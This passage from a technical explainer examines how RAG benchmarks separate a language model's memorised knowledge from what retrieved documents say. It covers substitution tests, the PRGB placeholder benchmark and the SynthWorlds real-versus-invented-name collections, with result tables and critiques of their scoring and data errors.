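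Six automatic filters removed bad items. A further check of 200 random items found that the replacement was always in the passage, the original was always gone, and the text had always changed but was still a reasonable length. The true failure rate on these four points is therefore probably below about 1.5%. But the filters had already imposed two of the four conditions, and none of the four concerns meaning. The 200 items also all came from the SQuAD half of the data.

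The altered passages can contain errors. In an example that Ju and colleagues print from the TriviaQA half, the question asks which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the expected answer is now "Sri Lanka". The altered passage, as printed, still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives, so a model that reads it correctly and answers "Maldives" would be counted as relying on memory. Another passage says the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and renames a baseball team the Amritsar White Sox. The program also leaves pronouns and shortened names unchanged, so a man who replaces Marie Curie may still be "she" in the next sentence.

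Ju and colleagues designed the set mainly for training. They did not run a closed-book test or test any models on it, so its items may not contradict what a given model remembers. If a model knew the answers to 30% of the 49,094 SQuAD items, about 15,000 would contradict its memory, and a tester would first have to identify them.

### What newer models do

Huang and colleagues built the CoFaithfulQA benchmark from questions on which a model's consistent answer contradicted an accurate document, so it needed no substitution. Two other models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, had to agree that there was a conflict, and human judges agreed with them about 90% of the time. In these conflicts the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, whereas a substitution test usually sets a false document against a correct memory.

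They also tested the same models on ConFiQA, an existing benchmark with deliberately false texts. The average memorisation ratios were very different:

| Model | Accurate document, wrong memory (CoFaithfulQA) | False document (ConFiQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20% | 84% |

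As models get larger, the ratio climbs steeply with false documents but stays about the same or falls with accurate ones. If larger models relied more on memory regardless of the document, the ratio should rise with both kinds. One explanation is that larger models are better at detecting when a document is wrong.

The comparison isn't clean, though, because the questions differ and a model's wrong answers from memory may be easier to override than its right ones. ConFiQA also includes questions that require several steps of reasoning. Huang and colleagues report only one set of conflicts for CoFaithfulQA, so the wrong answers it was built around may not be in every model's memory.

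Fouilhé and colleagues report results for newer models, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their basic prompt is one false sentence followed by a question: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Across all 31 models and six kinds of fact, larger models gave the remembered answer more often. The average rate of remembered answers ranged from 7% for company founders and headquarters to 58% for the official languages of countries.

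Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect on the rate of remembered answers. It lowered that rate by about 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by about 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

The wording of the question mattered far more. With the prompt above, Qwen3-14B gave the real capital 0% of the time. Replacing the question and answer format with an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is", raised the rate to 71%. Adding "of course", as in "Of course, the capital of Poland is", raised it to 95%. The words "of course" invite an appeal to common knowledge, so the difference isn't just noise, but a tester who tried only one of these wordings could have reported a rate as low as 0% or as high as 95%. The models received the prompts as plain text, without the chat format that assistants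 normally use, and had only ten tokens (word pieces) to reply, so these rates may not carry over to normal use.

When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the same claim, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Mechanically swapping a false answer into a document is usually less convincing, because the rest of the document still describes the original. Tests like Faithfulness-QA may therefore overstate how often models would answer from memory when given a coherent document.

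Neither study included the largest commercial models. The nearest evidence for those models is the *RAG-Stress* experiment, in which GPT-5.6 mostly did not give the planted answers.

### Separating help from harm

When a model scores lower on altered documents than on the originals, the drop has two parts. On the originals, memory helped, and on the altered documents it got in the way. The imaginary entities of Basmov and colleagues provide a midpoint where memory does neither:

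- Help from memory = score on texts that agree with memory − score on imaginary texts
- Harm from memory = score on imaginary texts − score on contradicting texts

Model A from the earlier examples scores 92% on the originals, 80% with invented names and 56% with substituted answers. Memory therefore raises the score by 12 points when it agrees with the document and lowers it by 24 when it doesn't. A tester who used only the original and substituted versions would see a 36-point drop and might attribute all of it to the conflict.

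Basmov and colleagues' plain one-sentence texts were too easy for memory to help much, and memory clearly hurt only the GPT models. The researchers used questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly without a text. They didn't select questions separately for each of the other models, so some of the texts may not have contradicted what those models remembered.

The comparison became more informative when they made the texts hypothetical. "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights" doesn't tell you what the Zogloxians fought for, so the right response is to decline to answer. Models often answered anyway, and memory made this worse or better depending on the version:

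| Text | Effect of memory | Typical effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for women's rights. | The phrase matches what the model remembers, so it answers | Lower than for the imaginary text |
| The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | None | Baseline |
| Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for immigrants' rights. | The phrase conflicts with what the model remembers, so it declines | Higher than for the imaginary text |

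So most models did best on the contradicting texts, but partly because they declined to answer on account of the conflict, when they should have declined because of the word "might". A tester who used only those texts would have overestimated how well the models understood "might". Llama 2 was an exception, because it more often gave the remembered answer when there was a conflict. The effects also appeared in models that had handled conflicts in plain statements almost perfectly, so a good result on simple sentences doesn't guarantee one on more complicated text.

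### Should a model follow a false document?

So far, the substitute answer has counted as correct. But Marie Curie did not grow up in Lisbon, and a person who read that she did might reasonably suspect a mistake. Should a model be marked down for suspecting one too?

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2025) scores a model on whether it follows the document, even when the document is absurd. One part of the benchmark uses about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions from school tests, each paired with a passage that a language model wrote to support a wrong answer. For example, one question asks why a branch floats on water, and its passage claims that wood is magnetic. The tested model gets the point if it picks "Wood is magnetic". GPT-4o scored 96.3% on the questions without a passage and 47.5% with one.

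The 96.3% score counts true answers as correct, while the 47.5% score counts false ones as correct, so a model that always gave the true answer would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second. But the prompt told the models to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and people could find the expected answer in the passage 95% of the time. By that instruction, GPT-4o failed on about half of the questions.

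ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark by Wu, Wu and Zou, instead scores whether the model chooses the better source. The model should follow the document when it is right and keep its own answer when the document is wrong, for example if it claimed that wood is magnetic.

Suppose a model's memory of a kind of fact is right with probability *p*, and a document is right with probability *d*. If the errors are independent, and the two disagree but one of them is right, the odds that it is the document are

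*d*(1 − *p*) : *p*(1 − *d*)

If documents are right 95% of the time and the model gets a famous fact right 99% of the time, memory is the better choice in about 84% of conflicts between the two. For an obscure fact that the model gets right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7), the document is the better choice in about 89%. To be right as often as possible, a model should therefore rely on its memory for national capitals and on the document for little-known companies.

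A substitution test penalizes a model for rejecting false documents. The altered documents are nearly always false, so a model that detected every false document and answered truthfully would have a memorisation ratio of 100%. A model that ignored all documents would have the same ratio on questions it remembers. To distinguish the two, a tester also needs conflicts in which the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, as in CoFaithfulQA. The first model would follow the document in those cases, while the second would keep giving its wrong answer.

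Which standard is appropriate depends on what the user is asking for:

| Use | Standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from a contract or staff handbook | Follow the document | The document decides what is true |
| Summarizing or extracting facts from a text | Follow the document | The user wants to know what the text claims |
| Answering from updated technical documentation | Follow the document | The model's memory is probably out of date |
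| Answering factual questions from web searches | Choose the better source | Pages may be wrong or planted |
| Looking up medical information in mixed sources | Choose the better source, and mention the conflict | A false answer could hurt someone |

Fouilhé and colleagues give an example of why a model shouldn't use one rule for every document that contradicts its memory. A model trained before the summer of 2026 remembers Argentina as the football world champions, and it should accept a prompt saying that Spain beat Argentina in the final. But a model that readily accepts new claims is also easier to mislead with false ones.

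Often the most useful reply is something like "The document says Lisbon, but she grew up in Warsaw." It reports the document accurately without misleading anyone. A scoring program that looks for a single answer may classify it as original, substitute or other, depending on how the program searches the text.

The wording of the question can also determine whether the model should give the true answer or the document's answer. Huang and colleagues compared a plain question with a prompt that presents the document as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". On the single-fact questions in ConFiQA, the Bob prompt cut Llama-3-8B's memorisation ratio from 59% to 17%. The model may have interpreted the plain question as a request for the true answer, which is reasonable when the question doesn't mention the document.

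Testers who want to measure how well a model follows documents should say in the prompt that the document overrides the model's memory. They should also choose substitute answers that could be true. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on, counting only original and substitute answers. A new holiday allowance or a change of chief executive is more plausible, so it gives the model less reason to reject the document.

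## Building a test whose facts can be refilled

A value slot lets a tester change the false answer in a document without rewriting the rest. In *PRGB Benchmark*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used such slots to build the Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark, or PRGB, which has 3,887 questions in English and 3,387 in Chinese. The researchers, nearly all at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, released it in July 2025 and published a revised paper at the AAAI conference in 2026.

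PRGB tests only the model that writes the answers. Every question comes with a set of documents, so a bad search can't lower the score.

### From a list of facts to documents with blanks

The raw material is a list of *triples*. A triple records one fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as (Marie Curie, grew up in, Warsaw). The construction has six steps:

1. The researchers take 224 well-known subjects, called parent entities, from Wikipedia categories such as sports events, awards and fictional entities.
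2. They generate more specific child entities for each parent, 2,272 in all. If the parent is the Olympic Games, the 2016 Games could be a child.
3. They extract facts about the parents and children. After a manual check they have 16,033 triples, or about six per entity.
4. They remove the value from a triple and have GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Max write a document about the subject, with a blank where the value belongs.
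5. They generate candidate values of the same type as the original, so that a date replaces a date, and work out the right answer for each. English questions have 4.4 candidates on average.
6. They produce distracting documents by the same method, so that the writing style doesn't give away which document matters.

In step 4, the models also add other true facts about the subject to the document, which makes it more like an ordinary article, but those facts can clash with the new value. If a document has a blank for the city where Marie Curie grew up but also mentions her Warsaw school, any city except Warsaw contradicts the rest of the text.

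The distracting documents come in three levels of difficulty. The examples here are made up, for a question about the 2016 Olympics:

| Level | Subject of the distracting document | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A child of a different parent | A film award ceremony |
| Moderate | Another child of the same parent | The 2020 Olympics |
| Hard | The parent itself | The Olympic Games in general |

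The parent makes a hard distractor because a general statement about the Olympics may conflict with what the main document says about 2016.

### One question through three fillings

According to *PRGB*, AQ-MedAI's code page for the project, the program picks three of the candidate values at random for each question. It fills the blank with one of them, adds four weak distractors, four moderate ones and one hard one, and asks the model the question. It then does the same with the other two values and averages the three scores.

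One of the questions is "When did Mozart perform the Turkish March?" Tan and colleagues show it with a document that gives the date as November 9, 1786, and a distractor in which the singer Bobby McFerrin performs the piece on October 7, 1783. GPT-4o answered with McFerrin's date. The first row below is GPT-4o's real reply, and the other two are invented to show the scoring.

| Date in the blank | Model's reply | Score |
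|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1786 | October 7, 1783 | 0 |
| March 3, 1784 | March 3, 1784 | 1 |
| June 12, 1790 | June 12, 1790 | 1 |

The model gets 67% for this question, although a stricter tester could demand three correct replies.

Comparing the wrong replies across fillings can also help explain them. If the model had answered "October 7, 1783" every time, the McFerrin document would be the likely cause. If it had kept giving a date that appears in none of the documents, that date would probably have come from memory. PRGB's published scores are averages, so they don't show which of these happened more often.

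The McFerrin date is also impossible, since he was born in 1950. Mozart was alive in 1783, which gives a model interpreting the documents some reason to connect a performance that year with him. GPT-4o's mistake may therefore come partly from what it learned about the two men in training, even though the wrong date came from a document.

Refilling also slows what *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* calls "benchmark aging", in which models learn the answers to test questions that developers reuse for training. But PRGB's data files are public, and a model that trains on them could learn the four or so candidate values for each question. Anyone who plans to use the test for years should write new values and keep them private. Writing new values is much less work than writing new documents, though someone still has to check that each value fits.

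### Three families of questions

There are 816 English questions on filtering, 2,042 on combination and 1,029 on reasoning. The examples below are shortened from the paper, except the plain comparison example, which is made up.

| Family | Type | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Single fact | When did Mozart perform the Turkish March? | Find one fact among the distractors |
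| Combination | Explicit | Which countries hosted the 2016 and 2020 Olympics? | Find the same fact about two subjects |
| Combination | Multi-value | Which cities hosted the 2018 World Cup? | List every value |
| Combination | Multi-scenario | What shape are eucalyptus leaves? | Collect the answers for different eucalyptus trees |
| Reasoning | Comparison | Which of two festivals is older? | Compare values |
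| Reasoning | Inheritance | What does Harvard charge for borrowing books? | Apply a statement about Ivy League universities |
| Reasoning | Relationship | Is there a toll between Guangzhou and Shenzhen? | Apply a rule that expressways within a province are free |
| Reasoning | Comparison with deduction | What safety measures do Tesla and Mercedes have? | Recognize airbags and alarms as safety measures |

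Some of the reasoning questions require memory. In the printed examples, the documents don't mention that Harvard belongs to the Ivy League or that Guangzhou and Shenzhen are in the same province, so the model has to know these facts already. A model with little general knowledge could therefore lose points even if it understood every document perfectly. The reasoning score measures a mixture of reading, inference and background knowledge. It's reasonable to want all three from a RAG system, but combining them makes the score harder to interpret.

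### The quality check

Since language models wrote the documents, Tan and colleagues used several strong models to look for faulty questions. They removed the distractors, gave the models the relevant triples along with each question, and noted the questions that more than one model still got wrong, which were about 30% of the total. People then reviewed and corrected those questions, checking that the values fitted the documents and that the expected answers were right.

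A failure rate of 30% is high for questions that come with the answer or the facts needed to work it out. The paper doesn't break the 30% down into faulty questions and difficult ones. The check could also miss some faults in the other 70%. A model that has the triple can answer correctly even if the document contradicts itself, so passing doesn't prove that the document alone is enough to answer the question. A tester who copies this method should add a run with only the document and have people read a random sample of the questions that passed.

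GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Max wrote the documents and also took the test, so they might have benefited from a familiar style. Tan and colleagues had various models rewrite the material in other styles and found that GPT-4o's accuracy stayed within a point of 67%. This somewhat eases the concern about style, but it doesn't show whether the facts are consistent.

### Results for models from 2025

The models in the paper date from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are several generations old. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score in both languages, with 84.89% in English and 87.33% in Chinese. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came next, with 82.96% and 85.74%. Here are some of the English results:

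| Model | Overall | Filtering | Combination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 84.9% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0% | 93.2% | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 78.7% | 90.6% | 78.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 70.3% | 84.0% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 79.1% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 65.4% | 84.8% | 61.1% | 58.5% |
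| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 76.8% | 88.4% | 76.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 64.7% | 83.2% | 58.9% | 61.5% |

Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, made a bigger difference than size. The smallest of these Qwen3 models with thinking on beat the largest with thinking off by 6.5 points. Scores on combination questions rose the most, by 12 to 17 points, presumably because the model has to keep track of several documents. Tan and colleagues examined the written reasoning and concluded that it helped models weigh the distractors, while models that answered directly tended to choose a misleading answer.

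Larger models were not consistently better at filtering. The paper attributes this partly to paraphrasing. For example, GPT-4 models sometimes lost a point for shortening a full date to the month and year.

Small differences in the overall scores mean little. Seven models scored between 78% and 79.2% in English, and with 3,887 questions the margin of error is at least one percentage point either way.

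Few later results are available. AQ-MedAI added one model to its leaderboard, DeepSeek-R1-0528, which scored 86.68% in Chinese. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training models to rely on documents, gives the most useful newer figures, 78.2% and 75.9% for the July 2025 updates of Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B respectively. The paper doesn't state the language, but its scores for the older Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B match the earlier English ones, so the new scores are probably for English too.

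The models that Tan and colleagues trained themselves did better. Their method rewards a model according to how much the probability of its answer falls when the most important supporting document is removed. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% when the reward also required a correct answer, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 89.5% without that requirement. Both beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's English score, although their training questions came from two other datasets.

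Much of that improvement came from ordinary training on examples, which already took the 8-billion-parameter model to 84.7%. In the paper's own table, the new reward added between 0 and 3.6 points on PRGB over a reward for correct answers alone, although the paper claims a lead of over three points in every comparison.

### What the distractors do

Tan and colleagues tested whether the harder distractors really were harder by giving Qwen2.5 models filtering questions with five distractors and varying the mixture. The table compares five weak distractors with a mixture of one weak, three moderate and one hard.

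| Model | English, all weak | English, mixed | Chinese, all weak | Chinese, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0% | 84.7% | 95.3% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 79.3% | 95.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.1% | 87.4% | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 85.4% | 84.6% | 95.9% | 93.1% |

In Chinese, all the models do about equally well when the distractors are irrelevant. When the distractors are similar to the right document, the smallest model loses 14.5 points and the largest loses less than three. A test with only irrelevant distractors would have hidden this difference.

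The English results are less convincing because the losses are smaller and don't fit well with the main results. Qwen2.5-32B scored 79.3% here with five distractors but 85.7% in the main test with nine, including four moderate ones and a hard one. More distractors should not have helped, so something else probably differed between the two experiments and changed the score by more than the distractors did.

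### Questions that depend on the filling

When each blank was filled three times, models often got a question right with one value and wrong with another. Across the Qwen2.5 models, this happened with around 30% of the questions. In different places, the paper describes this share as falling slowly, holding steady and rising as model size increases. The last description probably refers to the average score on these questions, which the figure also shows.

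Tan and colleagues take the 30% as evidence that the values influence models of every size. That may be true, but chance can produce the same result. The code's default temperature is 0.7, which means that a model can give different replies to exactly the same prompt. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability *p*, whatever the value in the blank. The chance of getting a mixture of right and wrong replies in three attempts is

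1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.89, that is 29%. So a model that was 89% reliable on every question would produce nearly the reported 30% even if the values made no difference. Real questions vary in difficulty, and the paper doesn't give the temperature for its own runs, so this calculation doesn't show that the 30% is due to chance. A tester could measure the effect of chance by running the same filling three times and seeing how often the replies are mixed. Only the excess over that rate would be due to the values.

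### Revised scores and mistakes in the tables

Two models' scores changed considerably between July 2025 and the AAAI paper. AQ-MedAI still lists the old ones, so it is easy to compare the English results:

| | GPT-4.1, old | GPT-4.1, new | GPT-4o, old | GPT-4o, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 60.79% | 72.27% | 60.89% | 70.89% |
| Filtering | 84.76% | 83.95% | 81.62% | 81.62% |
| Combination | 64.02% | 69.41% | 60.69% | 65.69% |
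| Reasoning | 35.37% | 68.03% | 44.83% | 64.83% |

The paper gives no reason for the changes. GPT-4.1's old reasoning score looked suspicious because it was 24 points below that of Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model. The code page lists an improvement in data quality as complete, and corrected questions could change a score. But the scores of the other 21 models did not change. If the researchers retested only the GPT models on corrected questions, the table now compares scores from different versions of the test.

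Three of the new GPT-4o figures also rose by exactly 10, 5 and 20 points, while the fourth didn't change, which would be strange for a new run. For nearly all the models, the overall score is the average of the three families' scores, weighted by the number of questions. GPT-4o's old scores fit that rule, but the new ones give an overall score of 68.8% instead of 70.89%. There may be a copying error. Until someone reruns both models, it is safest to leave them out of comparisons.

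The same weighted average shows another error. In the Chinese results, Gemma 3 12B is listed with 60.20% for filtering and 89.92% for combination, the reverse of the usual pattern. Those scores would give an overall score of about 70%, but the table lists 64.10%, which is exactly the result when the two are swapped. The code page reverses the same two columns in four more Chinese rows, but the paper has all four right.

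The paper also breaks down the Qwen2.5 models' combination scores by question type. The table's caption describes the data as English, but the totals exactly match the Chinese column of the main table, from 47.47% for the 7B model to 78.28% for Max. A similar table for reasoning also has the Chinese totals, so both tables appear to show Chinese results. The 7B model got 74% on explicit combinations but only 29% on multi-scenario questions, while Max got 87% and 75%. So the smaller model's main weakness was collecting an answer scattered over several documents. Among the reasoning questions, comparison with deduction was the hardest type for every model, and applying a rule about a relationship was the easiest.

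### Does refilling separate memory from context?

Tan and colleagues present the blanks as a way to "decouple" what the model remembers from what the documents contain. The method improves on an ordinary test because a model can't score well by reciting true facts. But the question still names Mozart, so, as with any substituted answer, a low score could mean either that the model read the documents poorly or that it relied on memory instead.

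For some questions, a model may have no remembered answer to prefer over the text. Few models are likely to have memorized the date on which Mozart performed the Turkish March, or which country the best mentor and disciple in East Asian martial arts can visit. The paper reports no closed-book scores, so we can't tell how many of the questions involve a conflict between memory and text.

The paper prints three errors, and none is a clear case of a model returning to the true value. In the Mozart and martial arts examples, GPT-4o took its answer from a distractor. In the eucalyptus example, it gave one leaf shape and left out the other. If these errors are typical, PRGB mostly measures how well a model copes with similar documents, and memory has little effect on the scores, but three examples are far too few to show that they are.

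A few extra runs would help, and the blanks make most of them easy. The table shows what they would reveal about model A (*m* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8, *u* = 0.5) and the earlier model that got the same 56% by reading badly and never using its memory, assuming that both remember equally many answers:

| Run | Model A | Poor reader that ignores its memory |
|---|---|---|
| False values in the blanks, as in PRGB | 56% | 56% |
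| Share of those replies that give the true value | 30% | 0% |
| True values in the blanks | 92% | 56% |
| False values, with invented names for the subjects | 80% | 56% |
| No documents, scored against the true values | 60% | 60% |

PRGB's standard run can't distinguish these two models, but putting the true values back separates them immediately. That needs no new documents, only one more filling per question. (The paper doesn't state whether the true value is ever among the random candidates. If it is, some of the published scores already include help from memory.)

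The closed-book run takes even less compute, because the prompts contain no documents. It would identify the questions where a conflict is possible and show how often a model can guess the expected false answer. Tan and colleagues made a closed-book comparison in *CTRL-RAG*, but on a different set of questions. Their trained model scored 83.8% with documents and 27.9% without, while the updated Qwen3-30B scored 72% and 29.1%. Since the two models remembered about the same amount, most of the difference between them must come from how they used the documents. The same comparison on PRGB would take one extra pass through the questions.

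## Comparing two matched document collections

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) has two versions of every document and question, one with real names and one with invented names. Each collection has thousands of documents, enough to test a whole RAG system, including the search. PRGB, by contrast, has no version with invented names, and AnonyRAG has no scores for its novels with the real names left in.

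### One set of facts, two worlds

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of triples. The construction has five steps:

1. The researchers start from entities on Wikipedia's lists of popular pages and add connected entities over 11 rounds. They give rarer relations a better chance, so that the sample doesn't consist mostly of facts like "located in". Then they keep only a dense core in which every entity has at least 19 links to the rest.
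2. GPT-4o-mini invents a name for each named entity. The prompt includes the entity's type, so that a river gets a name that suits a river.
3. Every date moves forward by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them.
4. GPT-5-mini writes a Wikipedia-style article about each invented entity from its list of facts.
5. The model tags the names in the article with their Wikidata numbers, then uses the tags to put the real names and dates back.

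Some names contain other names. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto has to become the University of Metrovale, or readers of the invented version will lose a clue about where the university is. The program therefore renames the city first and includes its new name in the prompt for the university.

Writing the invented version first keeps the model's memory out of the documents. A model writing about Austria may add something about Vienna that isn't in the list of facts, but it has no remembered facts to add about an invented country. In the finished pair, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935, corresponds to Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974. The two articles are almost identical apart from names and dates.

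Gu and colleagues left out heights, populations and similar figures because these can identify a renamed entity. A mountain 8,848 metres high, for example, is recognizable as Everest. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the 28 articles that were supposed to contain them and found no contradictions. Using the language models cost $372 in total, so another team could afford to generate a new pair of worlds when this one becomes outdated.

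### What the gap measures

The first task has 1,200 questions in each version, and each question requires two to four facts from different documents. In one, the model must give the year in which the screenwriter of "The City on the Edge of Forever" was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story. It has to identify the screenwriter as Harlan Ellison, whom the question doesn't name, and then find that he was nominated in 1971.

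The *knowledge advantage gap* is the score with real names minus the score with invented ones:

KA = *P*<sub>real</sub> − *P*<sub>synthetic</sub>

Without documents, the gap shows how much the model can answer from memory alone. With documents, it shows how much of that advantage remains. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives

KA<sub>without</sub> − KA<sub>with</sub> = (gain from documents with invented names) − (gain from documents with real names)

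A positive result means that documents help more where the model has no memory, so they partly make up for the lack. A negative result means that they help more where the model already had an advantage.

Gu and colleagues tested six models from 2025, and the paper's appendix lists exact question scores for four of them. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer and gives 100 for a perfect match. The table shows results for two of the models. In the third row, the model alternates between searching and reasoning, so it can look up Ellison after finding his name.

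| Documents | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| From one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| From repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| All the needed ones, plus others | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

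The near-zero scores in the first row confirm that the models can't answer the invented questions from memory. A single search raised both scores but widened the gap between them, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. Repeated searches narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively, compared with no documents.

The earlier formula doesn't predict this widening. It gives a score of *m* + (1 − *m*)*r* with real names and *r* with invented ones, so the gap should be *m*(1 − *r*), which shrinks as documents become more useful and leave fewer questions for memory to answer. If we treat F1 as the share of correct answers, GPT-5-mini has an *m* of about 0.216 and, after one search, an *r* of 0.244. These values predict a gap of 16 points, but the actual gap was 25. The formula assumes that *r* is the same for both versions, and here it evidently wasn't.

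The gap can narrow even when a model does worse on both collections. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the gap fell from 20.8 points with one search to 12.3 with repeated searches. But both scores also fell, from 41.0 to 30.7 with real names and from 20.2 to 18.4 with invented ones, because the model had trouble with the format that repeated searches required. Anyone reporting a gap should also give both scores.

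### When all the documents are there

In the last row of the table, the model gets the two to four documents it needs, mixed with enough irrelevant ones to make ten. All four models did at least as well with invented names. The two gpt-oss models did 9 and 10 points better, and GPT-5-mini did 2 points better, which could be chance. So unfamiliar names don't make these documents harder to read.

Gu and colleagues attribute the better scores to interference from memory, as in substitution tests, although here the documents are supposed to be true. Mistakes in the data may also contribute. One printed example gives the German emperor William I a godmother born when he was 84, presumably because the question reverses the relation. Such a mistake occurs in both versions, but it can clash with a model's memory only in the real version. Another kind of mistake affects only the real version. One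 example there has the historian Jules Michelet living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the program failed to change back.

### Whose memory is it?

If the models can read the invented documents, something else must cause the large gaps in the search conditions. Part of the cause is the search component, or *retriever*. With a single search, GPT-5-mini's retriever found 56% of the needed documents under real names and 45% under invented ones. With repeated searches, it found 59% and 52%.

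The paper concludes that retrieval quality is a main cause of the gap, but it probably isn't the only one. With repeated searches, Gemini's retriever found nearly as many of the needed documents on the invented version as on the real one (57.5% against 60.6%), but Gemini still scored 8.5 points lower on the invented version. Memory can fill in for a document the search missed. If the search finds the page about "The City on the Edge of Forever" but not the one about Ellison, a model may still remember the nomination. It has no memory of Ellison's invented counterpart, so missing that page usually leads to a wrong answer.

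Retrievers also learn from real text, and many of them are built on language models. HippoRAG 2, the system Gu and colleagues used, builds its index by having a language model extract entities and facts from the documents. Their results suggest that such systems may not work as well on unfamiliar material.

Research on other retrievers suggests the same. *Dense* retrievers convert questions and passages into lists of numbers and look for similar lists instead of matching words. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that on simple questions about entities, they do far worse than keyword search and mainly handle entities that were common in their training data. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (2025) attributes this to language models' limited knowledge of rarer entities. Invented names are the extreme case of rarity.

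A dense retriever may even rank passages higher when they contain the answer its language model favors. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* with pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer, such as "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie grew up in Lisbon". They measured how strongly the language model inside each retriever preferred the true answer, then checked whether the retriever ranked that sentence higher. In all eight retrievers, a stronger preference correlated with a larger ranking advantage for the true sentence, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52.

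The researchers also tried sentences that contained the expected answer but were about something else, such as where Curie worked instead of where she grew up. The correlations were weaker, at 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for all eight retrievers, which did not include HippoRAG 2. All of these tests used short template sentences and one-word answers that the retriever's language model already favored, so the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary documents.

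The bias matters for substituted answers as well as invented names. If a tester changes Warsaw to Lisbon in a passage, a retriever may rank the passage lower because of the change. If the passage is then left out of the prompt and the model answers "Warsaw", the tester may wrongly blame the model for ignoring it.

### Separating retrieval failures from reading failures

A test of reading should therefore give the model a fixed set of documents. In a test of the whole system, the tester can sort the answers by whether the search found everything the question needed:

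| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All needed documents found | Reading, memory or both | Reading failure, or memory overriding the text |
| Some needed documents missing | Memory, or a guess | Retrieval failure |

With invented names, memory drops out of the table, which leaves reading, guessing and the two kinds of failure.

Matched collections also allow a cleaner experiment, which Gu and colleagues didn't run. Every real document has an invented counterpart, so a tester can record which documents the search found for the real question and give the model the invented versions of the same ones. The first and last scores below are GPT-5-mini's, rounded, and the middle one is made up:

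| Names | Documents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Those found for the real question | 50 |
| Invented | Counterparts of the same documents | 35 |
| Invented | Those found for the invented question | 24 |

In this example, 15 of the 26 points come from what the model remembers and 11 from the retriever. Without the middle run, someone might attribute all 26 to the model and replace it, when a better retriever would have recovered nearly half of them.

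Keyword search would be a useful additional check because it doesn't use memorized facts. But it might do better with invented names than with real ones, since a made-up word like "Myrthwood" appears in few documents and is easy to match.

### Finding a way through the pages

In the second task, the model starts on one page and has to reach another by clicking links, without a retriever. For example, it might have to get from Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher, to the actor Ryan Reynolds. Each version has 1,000 pairs of pages. The shortest route is usually about five clicks and never more than 11, and the model gets 30 steps. In one condition it is given only the names of the links on each page, and in the other it is also given the page's text. The table gives the percentage of journeys that reached their target.

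| Model | Links only, real | Links only, invented | Gap | With text, real | With text, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 | 15.6 | 20.5 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 13.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 | 13.2 | 15.4 | 31.5 | 22.4 | 9.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 16.2 | 23.7 | 45.6 | 30.3 | 15.3 |
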